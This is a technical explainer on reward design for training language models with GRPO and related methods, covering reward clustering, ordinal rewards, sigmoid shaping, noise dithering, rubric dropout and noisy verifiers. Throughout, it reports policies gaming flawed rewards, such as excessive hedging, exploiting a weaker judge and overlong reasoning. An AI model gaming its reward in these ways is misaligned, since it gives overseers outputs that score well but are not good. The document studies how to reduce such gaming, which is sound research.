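With a tolerance of 3 points, Skywork V1 has a discriminative ability of 83% on this prompt but a specificity of only 25%. A policy trained on these scores would learn to answer "Djokovic" rather than "Cabal". That does no harm here, but the policy might be learning to prefer famous names to correct ones.

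### Why a perfect ranking still separates equal answers

Suppose answers are either bad (quality 0) or good (quality 1), and the reward model adds a bonus or penalty of up to 0.5 for irrelevant features. Bad answers then score between −0.5 and 0.5, and good ones between 0.5 and 1.5. Every good answer outscores every bad one, so this reward model would get a perfect score on a benchmark that tests only ranking. But two good answers tie only if their bonuses or penalties are identical, which almost never happens. With no tolerance for differences in score, discriminative ability is therefore 1 and specificity is 0.

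Unlike random noise, this bonus doesn't average out over many samples, because the same response always earns it.

A tolerance creates some ties but also hides some real differences. If every bonus in the range is equally likely, two equally good answers differ by more than ε with probability (1 − ε)². A good answer beats a bad one by more than ε with probability 1 − ε²/2. The average of discriminative ability and specificity is therefore

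[(1 − ε²/2) + (1 − (1 − ε)²)]/2 = 1/2 + ε − 3ε²/4.

The average of discriminative ability and specificity is highest at a tolerance of ε = 2/3, where discriminative ability is 7/9, specificity is 8/9 and the average is 5/6. A cutoff at 0.5, which changes every score above it to 1 and the rest to 0, achieves 1 on both measures.

The comparison favors the cutoff by assuming perfect placement, which nobody can achieve without already knowing which answers are good. If the cutoff is off by a distance δ, the average falls to 1 − δ + δ²/2, which is below 5/6 once δ exceeds about 0.18. The average of 5/6 for exact scores is also favorable, because it depends on the learner ignoring small gaps. Without that tolerance, the average for exact scores is only 1/2.

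The good and bad answers' scores may also overlap. Suppose the bonuses follow a normal distribution and the two quality levels are two standard deviations apart. Exact scores then rank the good answer first in 92% of good–bad pairs and the bad one first in 8%. A cutoff halfway between the levels ranks the good answer first in 71% of pairs and the bad one first in 2.5%, and the rest tie. Rounding removes most of the wrong rankings but also many correct ones. Viswanathan and colleagues proved that, with normal bonuses, the halfway cutoff still has a higher average than exact scores at any tolerance smaller than the distance between the levels.

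### How GRPO magnifies small differences

GRPO does not ignore small differences in reward. It divides by the spread of rewards in the group, so only the relative sizes of the gaps matter. Four responses with rewards of 1.02, 1.01, 1.00 and 0.99 get advantages of about 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, the same as if their rewards were 4, 3, 2 and 1. If rounding gives all four the same reward, every advantage is zero, which is what we want if the responses are equally good.

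*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes the same effect in groups where every response is a valid attempt and the rewards differ only slightly. *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports it in image generation. Scores kept rising during training while the pictures became oversaturated under one reward model and unnaturally dark under another. The paper attributes this to groups of similar images with nearly identical scores, which produce large updates because GRPO's update size is inversely proportional to the spread of scores in the group.

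To fix this, Wang and colleagues compare the images in pairs and reward each one by the share of comparisons it wins. This doesn't necessarily make the updates smaller. If the comparisons are consistent, four images win all, two thirds, one third and none of their comparisons, and GRPO turns these shares into advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34 again. Any improvement in that case has to come from better judgments about which image should win. They argue that pairwise comparisons are more reliable than separate scores when images are similar.

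A simpler option is to leave out the division, as in Dr. GRPO, a variant described in *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026). The advantages in the first example would then be 0.015, 0.005, −0.005 and −0.015. Each update would reinforce the irrelevant feature only slightly, but the effect could still add up over many updates, whereas tied scores would remove it entirely.

### Grouping scores that are close enough

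Reward clustering, an algorithm by Viswanathan and colleagues, works on an existing reward model without retraining it. For each group of responses to a prompt, it first estimates how uncertain each score is. It scores every response once normally and four more times with 2% dropout, meaning each part of the network has a 2% chance of being switched off. The more these four scores differ from the original score, the less certain the original is.

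Next, it computes the probability that the scores of two responses really differ by less than a chosen amount Δ. If their observed scores are g apart and have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, this probability is

Φ((Δ − g)/s) − Φ((−Δ − g)/s), where s = √(σ₁² + σ₂²)

and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The algorithm then merges the closest responses into clusters, as long as every pair in a cluster has a probability above a second setting, p*. Finally, it ranks the clusters by their average score and uses these whole-number ranks as rewards.

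For Skywork V1, Viswanathan and colleagues set Δ to 10 and p* to 0.8. If every score in the Wimbledon table had a standard deviation of 2, two answers could share a cluster only if their scores were within about 7.6 points. Djokovic, Strýcová and Hsieh would form the upper cluster, and the other four the lower one. The three winners in the upper cluster would tie, as they should, but Cabal and Farah would tie with two players who won nothing. The exact scores correctly order nine of the ten pairs of a winner and a non-winner, while the clusters correctly order six and leave four tied.

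Hsieh's score is also close enough to Cabal's to share a cluster with it, but the algorithm first groups Cabal's score with the lower scores, which are closer to it. So whether two responses tie can depend on which other responses are in the group.

The settings have to suit each reward model's scale, and Viswanathan and colleagues chose them using just 13 handwritten prompts. They set Δ to 0.08 for another reward model, ArmoRM. ArmoRM scored all eight Wimbledon answers between 0.031 and 0.084, so the algorithm would put them in one cluster unless dropout changed the scores considerably.

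Using ranks also discards the distance between clusters. If a group has two clusters, GRPO produces the same advantages whether they are 11 points apart or 30. An irrelevant preference strong enough to form its own cluster therefore has as much influence as a real difference in quality.

### Specificity gained and ranking lost

Viswanathan and colleagues tested the algorithm on the part of RewardBench 2 where a prompt can have several acceptable answers. They treated all acceptable answers to a prompt as equally good and all rejected ones as equally bad. They counted a gap between scores as a tie if it was at most 10% of the spread of scores for that prompt. The table compares exact scores, clusters and a median split, which gives 1 to the upper half of responses and 0 to the lower half. All figures are percentages.

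| Reward model | Discriminative ability: exact | Clusters | Median split | Specificity: exact | Clusters | Median split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2 | 97.4 | 67.6 | 42.4 | 52.5 | 60.4 |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1 | 96.0 | 67.3 | 45.2 | 50.4 | 60.1 |
| GRM | 97.0 | 82.6 | 66.5 | 41.4 | 78.5 | 59.4 |
| ArmoRM | 93.3 | 85.4 | 65.7 | 35.4 | 56.0 | 58.7 |

Clustering raises the average of specificity and discriminative ability for every reward model. The change is largest for GRM, whose specificity rises by 37 points while its discriminative ability falls by 14.

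The average treats both kinds of error as equally bad, and it isn't obvious that it should. RewardBench 2's own accuracy measure counts a prompt as correct only if every acceptable answer outscores every rejected one. By that measure, clustering reduced GRM's accuracy from 83.3% to 35.3% and Skywork V1's from 99.0% to 74.5%. The measure is strict, since a single tie between a good and a bad answer fails the prompt, but the policy does lose useful information when such answers tie.

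The median split coarsens scores without regard to where the real differences are. Suppose two of eight responses are good. The upper half then contains both good responses and two bad ones, so each good response beats only four of the six bad ones. That gives a discriminative ability of 67%, close to the figures in the table. If all eight are equally good, the median split still labels four of them as failures, and GRPO gives the two halves advantages of +1 and −1. A wide spread of rewards, which some researchers argue speeds learning, can't help if it doesn't reflect quality.

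Averaging the four dropout scores also failed to create ties, because an average of continuous scores is still continuous. It left specificity almost unchanged for three reward models and lowered it for GRM. The benchmark comparison did not include rounding to a fixed step, so it can't show how much the uncertainty estimates contribute. Varying the number of dropout passes from 3 to 12 made almost no difference.

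Ties also cause problems when they become too common. In *PAPO* (2026), the share of samples with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69% as a model trained on pass-or-fail scores.

### An experiment with a deliberate flaw

To see whether clustering changes what a policy learns, Viswanathan and colleagues built reward models with a known flaw. The models rewarded the main goal, following precise instructions, but also an irrelevant one, hedging by using words such as "possibly" and "maybe" and avoiding words such as "very" and "absolutely".

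The two reward models were trained on pairs of responses. In most pairs, one response followed the instructions and the other didn't. In the rest, both were equally correct and the hedged one counted as better. These hedging pairs made up 10% of the data for one model and 20% for the other.

Policies trained on the exact scores first got better at following instructions, then got worse. With 20% hedging pairs, they hedged heavily at the expense of correctness, and even with 10% their performance eventually declined. On a riddle whose answer was a casino, a policy trained on the 20% reward model kept adding "possibly" until it stopped giving a clear answer. With clustering, the policy gave a clear answer and had stopped changing it by step 64. Across the experiment, clustering allowed a little hedging but preserved performance on the main task.

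Clipping, which replaces extreme scores with an upper or lower limit, worked well with 10% hedging pairs but failed badly with 20%. Viswanathan and colleagues suggest that it weakened the main reward instead of containing the exploit. This could happen if responses reach the upper limit partly by hedging, because being correct then adds less to their score. Clipping also leaves small differences among scores within the limits, and GRPO magnifies them.

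In this experiment, the irrelevant preference was a minority of the training data by design. A real reward model can have many such preferences of unknown strength.

### Results with ordinary reward models

Viswanathan and colleagues then trained the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each of the four reward models from the benchmark. Half of the 60,000 training prompts covered mathematics and precise instructions, and half came from real conversations with chatbots. They used two strengths of KL penalty and tested the trained models on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, and on IFEval, which tests instruction following. This gave 24 comparisons between exact and clustered rewards, each based on three training runs.

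Clustering did better by more than one standard deviation in 10 of 24 comparisons, and the other 14 were classed as unchanged. The gains are unlikely to be due to chance, which would also have produced some clear losses. Estimating the uncertainty of the scores lengthened training by about 15%.

A result counted as "unchanged" can still include a serious failure. With Skywork V2 and the stronger KL penalty, the average MATH score fell from 51.6 to 33.4. The standard deviation across the three clustered runs was 28.3, which is what we would see if two runs scored about 50 and one scored about 1. In the failed run, the model answered the worked examples in the prompt instead of the question. That run lowered the average by about 16 points, but it also increased the standard deviation so much that the drop doesn't count as a loss. Viswanathan and colleagues report another failure with ArmoRM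 and the weaker KL penalty, and they point out that training on exact scores can fail in the same way.

The MATH results also suggest that clustering mostly prevented damage. The model scored 47.2 before this training. With GRM and the weaker KL penalty, training on exact scores lowered this to 39.5, while clustering lowered it only to 45.9. With Skywork V1 and the stronger penalty, exact scores raised it to 51.9, and clustering added only another 0.7.

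### Training on graded preferences

Engineers can also use coarse information when they train the reward model, instead of rounding its scores afterward. In the usual method, human raters say which of two responses is better, and the reward model learns scores that make those choices likely. An ordinal reward model also learns from how much better the raters found it. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) used graded preferences in this way. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, used seven levels, from "significantly worse" to "significantly better", and let the model learn the boundaries between them. If the difference between two scores is d, the probability that a rater chooses level k or lower is

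1/(1 + e^(d − ζₖ)),

where ζₖ is the boundary above level k.

On RewardBench, this reduced the number of wrongly ranked pairs from 433 to 282, and the average gap in favor of the wrong response fell from 3.8 points to 0.5. Part of the drop in the gap may reflect a smaller scale, which GRPO's division would undo. Afsharrad and colleagues tested their reward models on benchmarks and did not train policies with them.

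Ordinal reward models use levels for the raters' judgments but still give each response a continuous score. Viswanathan and colleagues describe them as structurally identical to discretized reward models, but two equally good responses can still get slightly different scores, and GRPO would magnify the difference. The learned boundaries might be useful for clustering, because the ones on either side of zero show how far apart two scores can be before raters stop calling the responses equal.

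Afsharrad and colleagues also found that levels added to a finished reward model can be inaccurate. When they fitted boundaries to the scores of ordinary reward models after training, the best of these predicted the exact level in only 16% of cases. Learning the scores and boundaries together raised this to 30%. Ordinary scores may therefore lack some of the structure that methods like clustering try to recover.

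### Flattening the top of the scale

Another approach keeps every difference but shrinks those among very high scores. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, subtract the score of a reference response and pass the result, x, through a sigmoid:

reward = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The reward lies between 0 and 1. Raising x from 0 to 1 adds 0.23 to it, but raising x from 4 to 5 adds only 0.01. Smaller gains at the top make sense if high scores are less reliable. Fu and colleagues found that the transformed reward tracked another model's judgments of quality until the reward reached about 0.8, after which the relationship weakened.

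The tests mainly used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm than GRPO that trains a second network, the critic, to predict rewards. After an adjustment for length, a small model trained on exact scores beat its starting point in 0.1% of comparisons, while one trained with the sigmoid did so in 71%.

Clipping failed here too, with a win rate of zero. Fu and colleagues limited each reward to within one standard deviation of a running average, so the limit could rise with the policy's scores. A fixed ceiling did reduce gaming of the reward.

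The sigmoid helped less with GRPO. In one experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, the win rate fell from about 68% to 52% with exact scores but stayed near 62% with the sigmoid. With Qwen3-4B, the sigmoid did slightly worse than exact scores, at 81% against 84%. Fu and colleagues think the sigmoid mainly stabilizes the critic, which GRPO doesn't have.

GRPO's division by the spread of the rewards is probably another reason. Suppose four responses score 4.6, 4.4, 4.2 and 4.0 points above the reference. The sigmoid squeezes them into a range of less than 0.01, but GRPO turns the results into advantages of about 1.25, 0.53, −0.35 and −1.42, which are close to the advantages from the original scores. The division enlarges differences that the sigmoid has shrunk, but it can't separate scores that rounding has made equal.

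Fu and colleagues found that, even with PPO, the sigmoid did little to improve the model's best performance during training. It mostly kept the model good for longer, so engineers didn't have to stop training at exactly the right moment.

### When the irrelevant preferences are large

The training results for clustering come from one base model and one algorithm, GRPO. GRPO magnifies small differences in scores by dividing by their spread, so clustering may help less with algorithms that don't do this. Viswanathan and colleagues' proofs assume only two levels of quality, with irrelevant preferences that vary equally at both. Viswanathan and colleagues also acknowledge that rounding may slow learning and lower the best performance a model can reach.

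The argument depends most on the assumption that irrelevant preferences are smaller than real differences in quality. The Wimbledon example violates this assumption. The correct answers in the table are spread over 18 points, and Farah, who won a title, scores below Sock, who didn't, so no cutoff can separate the winners from the others.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five high-quality reward models and found persistent problems with length, flattery of the user and overconfidence. They also found biases toward particular models' styles and biases based on the order of the answers.

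Several small biases can also add up. Suppose two responses tie when their scores are within 7.6 points, and that extra length, flattery and a confident tone are each worth 3 points. A response with all three gains 9 points and can move up a full rank. Because none of the three raises the reward alone, the policy is less likely to learn the combination gradually. Small real improvements are harder to learn gradually for the same reason.

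## Adding noise to pass-or-fail rewards, and spreading rewards over time

Rounding a reward model's scores raises its specificity by making equally good responses tie. A pass-or-fail verifier inevitably produces ties, and when every response in a GRPO group gets the same reward, the advantages are all zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

This happens most often on prompts that are very easy or very hard for the model. If each response passes with probability p, a group of G responses ties with probability

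p^G + (1 − p)^G.

A group of four ties 12.5% of the time when p is 0.5, 66% when p is 0.9 and 81% when p is 0.05. When p is 0.05, most of the groups that don't tie contain a single pass. That pass gets an advantage of +1.73, and each failure gets −0.58. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) points out that such updates are noisy because they depend on few successes.

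One remedy for ties between pass-or-fail rewards is to add random noise. Another, for agents that act over many steps, is to spread each reward over neighboring steps. Researchers proposed both methods to make learning faster and more stable, not to prevent gaming, and nearly all the evidence is about speed and stability.

### Breaking ties with noise

Wei, Yu and colleagues (2025) proposed reward dithering in *ReDit*. The algorithm scores a group of responses as usual, adds independent random noise with mean zero to each score, and computes the advantages from the noisy scores. The noise is either uniform between −a and +a or Gaussian with the same variance (a standard deviation of a/√3). In the main experiments, a was 5% of the highest reward.

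They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two sets of math problems, GSM8K and the harder MATH. For the geometry problems in Geometry3K, they trained a related model that reads images. All training used groups of four responses. The table shows test accuracy in percent, and the ReDit columns show results for the better of the two kinds of noise.

| Task | Before training | GRPO, 1,000 steps | ReDit, 1,000 steps | GRPO, 9,000 steps | ReDit, 9,000 steps |
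|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 84.9 | 85.7 | 89.2 | 89.1 | 90.8 |
| MATH | 39.0 | 47.9 | 50.0 | 48.0 | 52.6 |
| Geometry3K | 40.4 | 40.6 | 43.7 | 43.1 | 44.7 |

Wei and colleagues summarize this as matching ordinary GRPO in about 10% of the steps and beating it by 4% at equal length. The 10% figure is right, but on MATH it is mostly because GRPO had stopped improving. By step 1,000, GRPO's accuracy was already within 0.2 points of its final value. Faster learning is clearest on GSM8K. The 4% figure fits only MATH, where the gain was 4.5 points. The gains on the other two datasets were 1.7 and 1.6 points, and Geometry3K has only 601 test problems, so each of its scores has a standard error of about 2 points.

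But luck probably doesn't explain the whole pattern. Dithering also improved final accuracy by 2.2 to 3.5 points for four other language models, and by 1.6 to 1.8 points with three related algorithms in place of GRPO. No one seems to have independently replicated these results so far.

They also varied the amount of noise on GSM8K:

| Noise a | Gaussian, 1,000 steps | Gaussian, 9,000 steps | Uniform, 1,000 steps | Uniform, 9,000 steps |
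|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (GRPO) | 85.7 | 89.1 | 85.7 | 89.1 |
| 0.01 | 86.0 | 89.5 | 85.7 | 89.1 |
| 0.02 | 86.4 | 90.1 | 85.4 | 89.5 |
| 0.05 | 89.0 | 90.5 | 89.2 | 90.8 |
| 0.1 | 87.6 | 90.1 | 88.2 | 89.6 |
| 0.3 | 87.9 | 89.5 | 87.5 | 88.8 |
| 0.5 | 86.8 | 89.0 | 86.7 | 87.9 |

A noise level of 0.05 worked best, and with 0.5 the model ended up slightly worse than with no noise. Of eight schedules that changed the amount of noise during training, the best reached 91.8%. The other seven ended between 89.5% and 90.2%, no better than constant noise, so some of the best schedule's lead may be luck.

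### What noise does to a tied group

Suppose four responses all fail, and the noise adds 0.03, 0.01, −0.01 and −0.03 to their scores. The standard deviation is about 0.022, so GRPO gives them advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The model becomes more likely to repeat the first wrong answer and less likely to repeat the fourth, as strongly as if the first had really been better. Over many draws of the noise, each response is equally likely to land in each position, so its average advantage is zero.

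The same noise barely changes the advantages when some responses in a group pass and others fail. If the first response had passed, the advantages would have been 1.73, −0.53, −0.58 and −0.62, compared with 1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58 without noise.

Wei and colleagues think the random updates help the model explore when the ordinary update vanishes. Their results on noise size are hard to reconcile with this. GRPO divides by the spread of the scores, so in a tied group the scale of the noise cancels out, and a = 0.01 produces the same advantages as a = 0.05. If random updates in tied groups caused the improvement, both noise levels should have worked equally well, but a = 0.01 had barely helped after 1,000 steps.

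Two other results also count against this explanation. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the spread, so noise gives a tied group only tiny pushes, yet dithering still raised its accuracy by 1.6 points. And if ties were the main problem, it should help to skip tied groups, which a method called dynamic sampling does. It reached 88.0%, against 88.2% for ordinary GRPO in that comparison. (The paper lists the same nine GRPO scores elsewhere for training with a reward model, so one set may be mislabeled. The main GRPO result, 89.1%, is higher still.)

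Noise made no consistent difference when the rewards came from a reward model with continuous scores. This suggests that the benefit is related to discrete rewards, but not that ties are the reason.

Another possibility is that the noise drowns out trivial differences in reward. The GSM8K reward included small amounts for formatting, and one rule deducted 0.001 for each extra character after the end of the answer. If four correct responses differ only in that one has five extra characters, GRPO gives that one an advantage of −1.73. With a = 0.01, its average advantage shrinks to about −0.3, and with a = 0.05, to about −0.06. This would explain why more noise helped up to a point, but Wei and colleagues didn't test it, and it may not apply to MATH, where they used fewer scoring rules.

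### Which kind of variance speeds up learning

The theoretical case for dithering relies on a result from Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* They define reward variance as the variance of the reward across the responses a model is likely to give. If V is its average value at the start of training, the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

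V^(−1/3).

A reward with a thousandth of the variance therefore makes this minimum ten times as long.

A model that chooses between two responses shows why. Suppose it gives the first with probability p, and the rewards are r₁ and r₂. The rate at which its expected reward changes as it shifts toward the first response is

p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₂).

If the rewards are nearly equal, the slope is nearly flat and learning is slow.

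Wei and colleagues argue that adding noise with variance σ² raises the reward variance from V to V + σ² and so lowers the minimum time. But the theorem assumes that the reward depends only on the prompt and the response, and that the learner follows the exact gradient. Independent noise averages out of both r₁ and r₂, so it doesn't change the gradient. If r₁ and r₂ are equal, the gradient is zero for any σ², yet the modified formula gives a finite minimum time. Adding noise increases the variance of gradient estimates, which Razin and colleagues warn in a footnote not to confuse with reward variance. Even where the formula applies, a lower minimum time doesn't guarantee faster learning.

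*SoftmaxGRPO* (2026), which analyzes an algorithm that weights responses by a softmax of their rewards, also found that small zero-mean noise barely changes the average update. Flipping verdicts at random, however, shrinks the average reward gap between right and wrong answers. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that learning stops once the verdicts carry no information about which answers are right.

An earlier result had seemed to support less accurate rewards more generally. In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained T5 language models to answer ambiguous factual questions, using reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness. The reward models' accuracy ranged from about 44% to 77%, and moderately accurate reward models produced the best language models. They suggested that the most accurate reward models led to overfitting. However, the reward models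 used to evaluate the results were right only 70% to 78% of the time, and all the experiments used one dataset.

Razin and colleagues offer a better explanation. Accuracy measures only whether a reward model puts responses in the right order, so a perfectly accurate reward model can still give nearly equal scores to the responses that the model being trained is likely to produce. In their experiments with Pythia-2.8B, a reward model with perfect accuracy but a variance of 0.11 improved true quality more slowly than less accurate reward models with higher variance. Their explanation fits only part of the older result. The best reward models for relevance and completeness gave more variable scores than the most accurate ones, but the best one for factuality gave less variable scores.

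High variance also makes a policy learn the wrong thing faster when the reward model is inaccurate. Of four public reward models that Razin and colleagues compared, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gains in its own score, but it was inaccurate, and true quality didn't rise as much. In their longer runs, inaccurate reward models helped at first, but true quality then leveled off or fell as the policy exploited their errors.

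### Nonzero advantages without new information

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Save Your Saturated Data*, tested several ways to learn from tied groups. They kept only math problems that a model had solved in all eight attempts, then trained it further on those problems. (Ordinary GRPO could still learn a little, because the model sometimes failed on later attempts.)

One method, zero-padding, adds two or three imaginary failures to each group when computing the mean and spread. With two imaginary failures, eight correct responses each get an advantage of +0.5. This reinforces all eight equally, so the model gets no information about which are better. Another method prompts the model to write two deliberately wrong solutions and adds them to the group, so the model has real mistakes to learn from. The table shows average scores on eight benchmarks.

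| Method | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 28.2 | 35.8 |
| GRPO | 28.9 | 38.7 |
| Zero-padding, two failures | 29.2 | 32.9 |
| Zero-padding, three failures | 30.7 | 35.9 |
| Real wrong solutions | 31.5 | 41.2 |

The real wrong solutions helped both models most. Zero-padding helped the smaller model but clearly hurt the larger one, so a nonzero advantage alone isn't reliably useful. This supports the view that a learner benefits mainly from differences between better and worse responses. It doesn't test dithering directly, because zero-padding pushes every correct response upward, while noise pushes them in random directions.

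Noise may help more in older kinds of reinforcement learning, where an agent often repeats whichever action currently looks best. *Exploration by Random Reward Perturbation* (2025) adds Gaussian noise to the rewards and gradually removes it during training, so the agent tries more actions early on.

### Spreading a reward over neighboring steps

A robot that pushes a block into a bin may get its reward at the exact moment the block touches the bin. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent learns to predict the results of its actions and the rewards they will earn, then uses these predictions to plan or practice. *DreamSmooth* (Lee, Abbeel and Lee, 2023) found that leading methods often failed to predict such isolated rewards at all.

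The usual squared-error penalty encourages the agent to predict zero reward. If the true reward is 1 on a single step and the agent predicts it one step early, the penalty is 1 for the false alarm plus 1 for the miss. If the agent always predicts zero, the total penalty is only 1.

DreamSmooth replaces the reward on each step with a weighted average of the rewards on nearby steps. A reward of 1 spread evenly over nine steps becomes a reward of 1/9 on each step. A roughly correct prediction then has a much smaller error than predicting no reward. If the prediction is one step early, its total squared error is 2/81, compared with 9/81 for predicting zero throughout.

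If smoothing averages only past rewards and adjusts for discounting, the best policy under the smoothed rewards is also best under the original ones. Lee and colleagues argue that this also holds for averages that include future rewards, because smoothing leaves an episode's total reward unchanged. But their method can change the total, because at the end of an episode it fills out the average by repeating the last step's reward. With a nine-step average, a reward of 1 on the last step contributes about 1.67 to the smoothed total, so an agent could prefer it to a reward of 1.5 earned earlier.

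Smoothing helped on three tasks where rewards were hard to predict: handling objects on a desk with a robot arm, turning a cube with a robotic hand, and dumping rocks into a truck with a wheel loader. It made little difference on two standard benchmarks, the DeepMind Control Suite and Atari games, where prediction was already easy.

When the average included future rewards, the agent predicted rewards better for 15 of 19 achievements in Crafter, a survival game, but played worse. Lee and colleagues attribute the worse play to false positives, because the agent had learned to expect rewards it hadn't yet earned. In a follow-up test, averaging over past rewards worked best and averaging over future rewards worked worst.

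Smoothing also can't help until the agent has succeeded at least once, since an average of zeros is zero. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *SLOPE* that when a task rewards only final success, even a perfectly accurate reward prediction is zero almost everywhere, so it gives the agent no direction. *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning* (2026) uses a mathematical model of an agent that learns to chase a moving target, and finds that learning is slow mainly because so few places earn a reward, not because rewards come late.

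SLOPE instead adds a bonus for progress. If Φ(s) is an estimate of how promising situation s is, a move from s to s′ earns

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where r is the original reward and γ is the discount factor. Li and colleagues take Φ from the agent's own deliberately optimistic estimates of future reward, and their method beat leading alternatives across more than 30 tasks. As long as Φ stays fixed, the bonuses don't change which policy is best. With no discounting, an agent that returns to where it started gains exactly nothing from them, so they wouldn't pay a racing boat for going in circles. Hand-designed bonuses often lack this property, and Li and colleagues warn that they make agents prone to reward hacking.

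### Randomness that did reduce gaming

Wei and colleagues measured accuracy using simple scoring rules that they considered hard to exploit, so the ReDit experiments don't test whether noise prevents gaming. If a verifier accepted a certain kind of wrong answer, independent noise would leave that answer's average reward unchanged.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions, using a cheap AI judge to check each response against a list of criteria. At every step, they dropped a random 30% or 50% of the criteria from the reward, using the same selection for all responses to a prompt. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge graded the model on separate test questions.

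Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter model gamed the weaker judge. On the science test, its score from the stronger judge peaked at 67.5% and then fell by 21.5 points by step 600. With half the criteria dropped, the score fell by 16.4 points from a similar peak. Averaged over the last 200 steps, dropout raised the stronger judge's scores by 7 points on the science test and 2 on the medical one. The model's reward on the full list of training criteria hardly changed. Dropout therefore slowed the gaming but didn't stop it. One of the smaller models gained nothing on the medical test from dropping half the criteria.

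Unlike ReDit's randomness, this randomness has an effect that depends on what a response does. A response that leads only because it meets the "well-organized" criterion loses its lead whenever that criterion is missing, while one that is better on many criteria usually stays ahead. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this as an intuition rather than an established mechanism. GRPO also divides by the spread of the rewards, which may contribute because it can turn a random choice of criteria into something like a majority vote.

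Near-duplicate criteria weaken the effect. If three criteria reward the same habit and each has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped 12.5% of the time. Dropping similar criteria as a block raises this to 50%, and doing so further improved the stronger judge's scores at the same overall dropout rate.

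## Verifiers that make random mistakes, and random rewards

Rewards are often noisy even when nobody adds noise, because verifiers make mistakes. A program that compares answers with a key may reject "0.5" because the key says "1/2", and a language model acting as a judge may accept a response that is just a colon. Gupta and Joshi found that rule-based verifiers tend to reject correct answers, while language-model verifiers tend to accept wrong ones. On MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 math problems, one rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language-model verifier rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

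### How random errors weaken the signal

Let ρ⁺ be the probability that the verifier accepts a wrong answer, and ρ⁻ the probability that it rejects a correct one. If nothing else about the answer affects these probabilities, a correct answer earns 1 − ρ⁻ on average and a wrong one earns ρ⁺. The difference is

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻,

and a policy with accuracy a earns an average of

ρ⁺ + J × a.

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which removes the constant ρ⁺. Random errors therefore multiply the learning signal by J. In the MATH-500 example, J is about 0.90 for the rule-based checker and 0.50 for the language model. As long as J is positive, a more accurate policy still receives a higher average reward.

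GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the noisy rewards, σ, so the average gap in advantage between a correct answer and a wrong one is J/σ. Random errors usually increase σ. Suppose ρ⁺ is 0.2 and ρ⁻ is 0.3, so J is 0.5. If the model is right half the time, the errors reduce the gap from 2 to about 1, roughly in proportion to J. If it is right only 10% of the time, they reduce the gap by about two thirds, from 3.3 to 1.2.

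*Rate or Fate?* uses this gap to model training over time. If p is the share of wrong answers, it changes at a rate proportional to

−(J/σ) × p²(1 − p)².

When J is positive, wrong answers eventually die out, however noisy the verifier is. When J is zero, accuracy tends neither to rise nor to fall, and when J is negative, wrong answers come to dominate. If J is positive but training includes a KL penalty, the policy is instead predicted to settle at an accuracy that depends on J, so noise lowers final accuracy as well as slowing learning.

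The paper tested these predictions by training Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems for 1,410 steps while randomly changing the verdicts of a test suite. Accuracy before training was about 12.8%.

| J | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
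| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of learning matches the sign of J. The runs were too short to show whether the noisy verifiers would eventually have produced the same accuracy as the exact one. The collapse at J = −0.1 is far more severe than the mathematical model implies, since in that model change slows as accuracy approaches zero. *Rate or Fate?* suggests that the failing language model wrote longer responses, which hit the length limit and scored zero even when they might have been correct.

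The two runs with J = 0.3 ended at different accuracies. The paper derives that, late in training, wrong answers die out faster if the verifier never rejects correct ones, and it cites this experiment as support. But the run in which the verifier never rejected correct programs did worse. The formula can explain this, because the late advantage applies only when the model is right more than half the time. At an accuracy of 13%, J/σ is 1.56 if the errors are all wrong rejections and 0.68 if they are all wrong acceptances. (Ties reduce this difference. In groups of eight, the size used in the experiment, wrong rejections leave a signal only about 25% stronger.)

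### How much noise a model can tolerate

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 math problems and reversed the rewards for a random share of them, so that every correct answer to those problems earned 0 and every wrong one earned 1. With no rewards reversed, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 5% to a peak of 75.85%. With rewards reversed on 40% of problems, it peaked at 72.02%. At 50%, J is zero and training failed.

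At 40%, J is only 0.2, so the formula suggests much slower learning, yet accuracy leveled off within 150 steps. Lv and colleagues think this is because wrong answers often contain useful reasoning, and the model mainly learns to use reasoning skills it already has. To test this, they stopped checking answers and rewarded the model for using any of 40 phrases such as "First, I need to". Accuracy peaked at 70.21%, then declined as the model learned to game the new reward, reasoning at such length that it ran out of space before answering.

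Both J and the model being trained matter. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in the same study when the verdicts were reversed on only 30% of problems, a J of 0.4. Lv and colleagues attribute its low tolerance to weaker reasoning, since it also did worse with exact verdicts.

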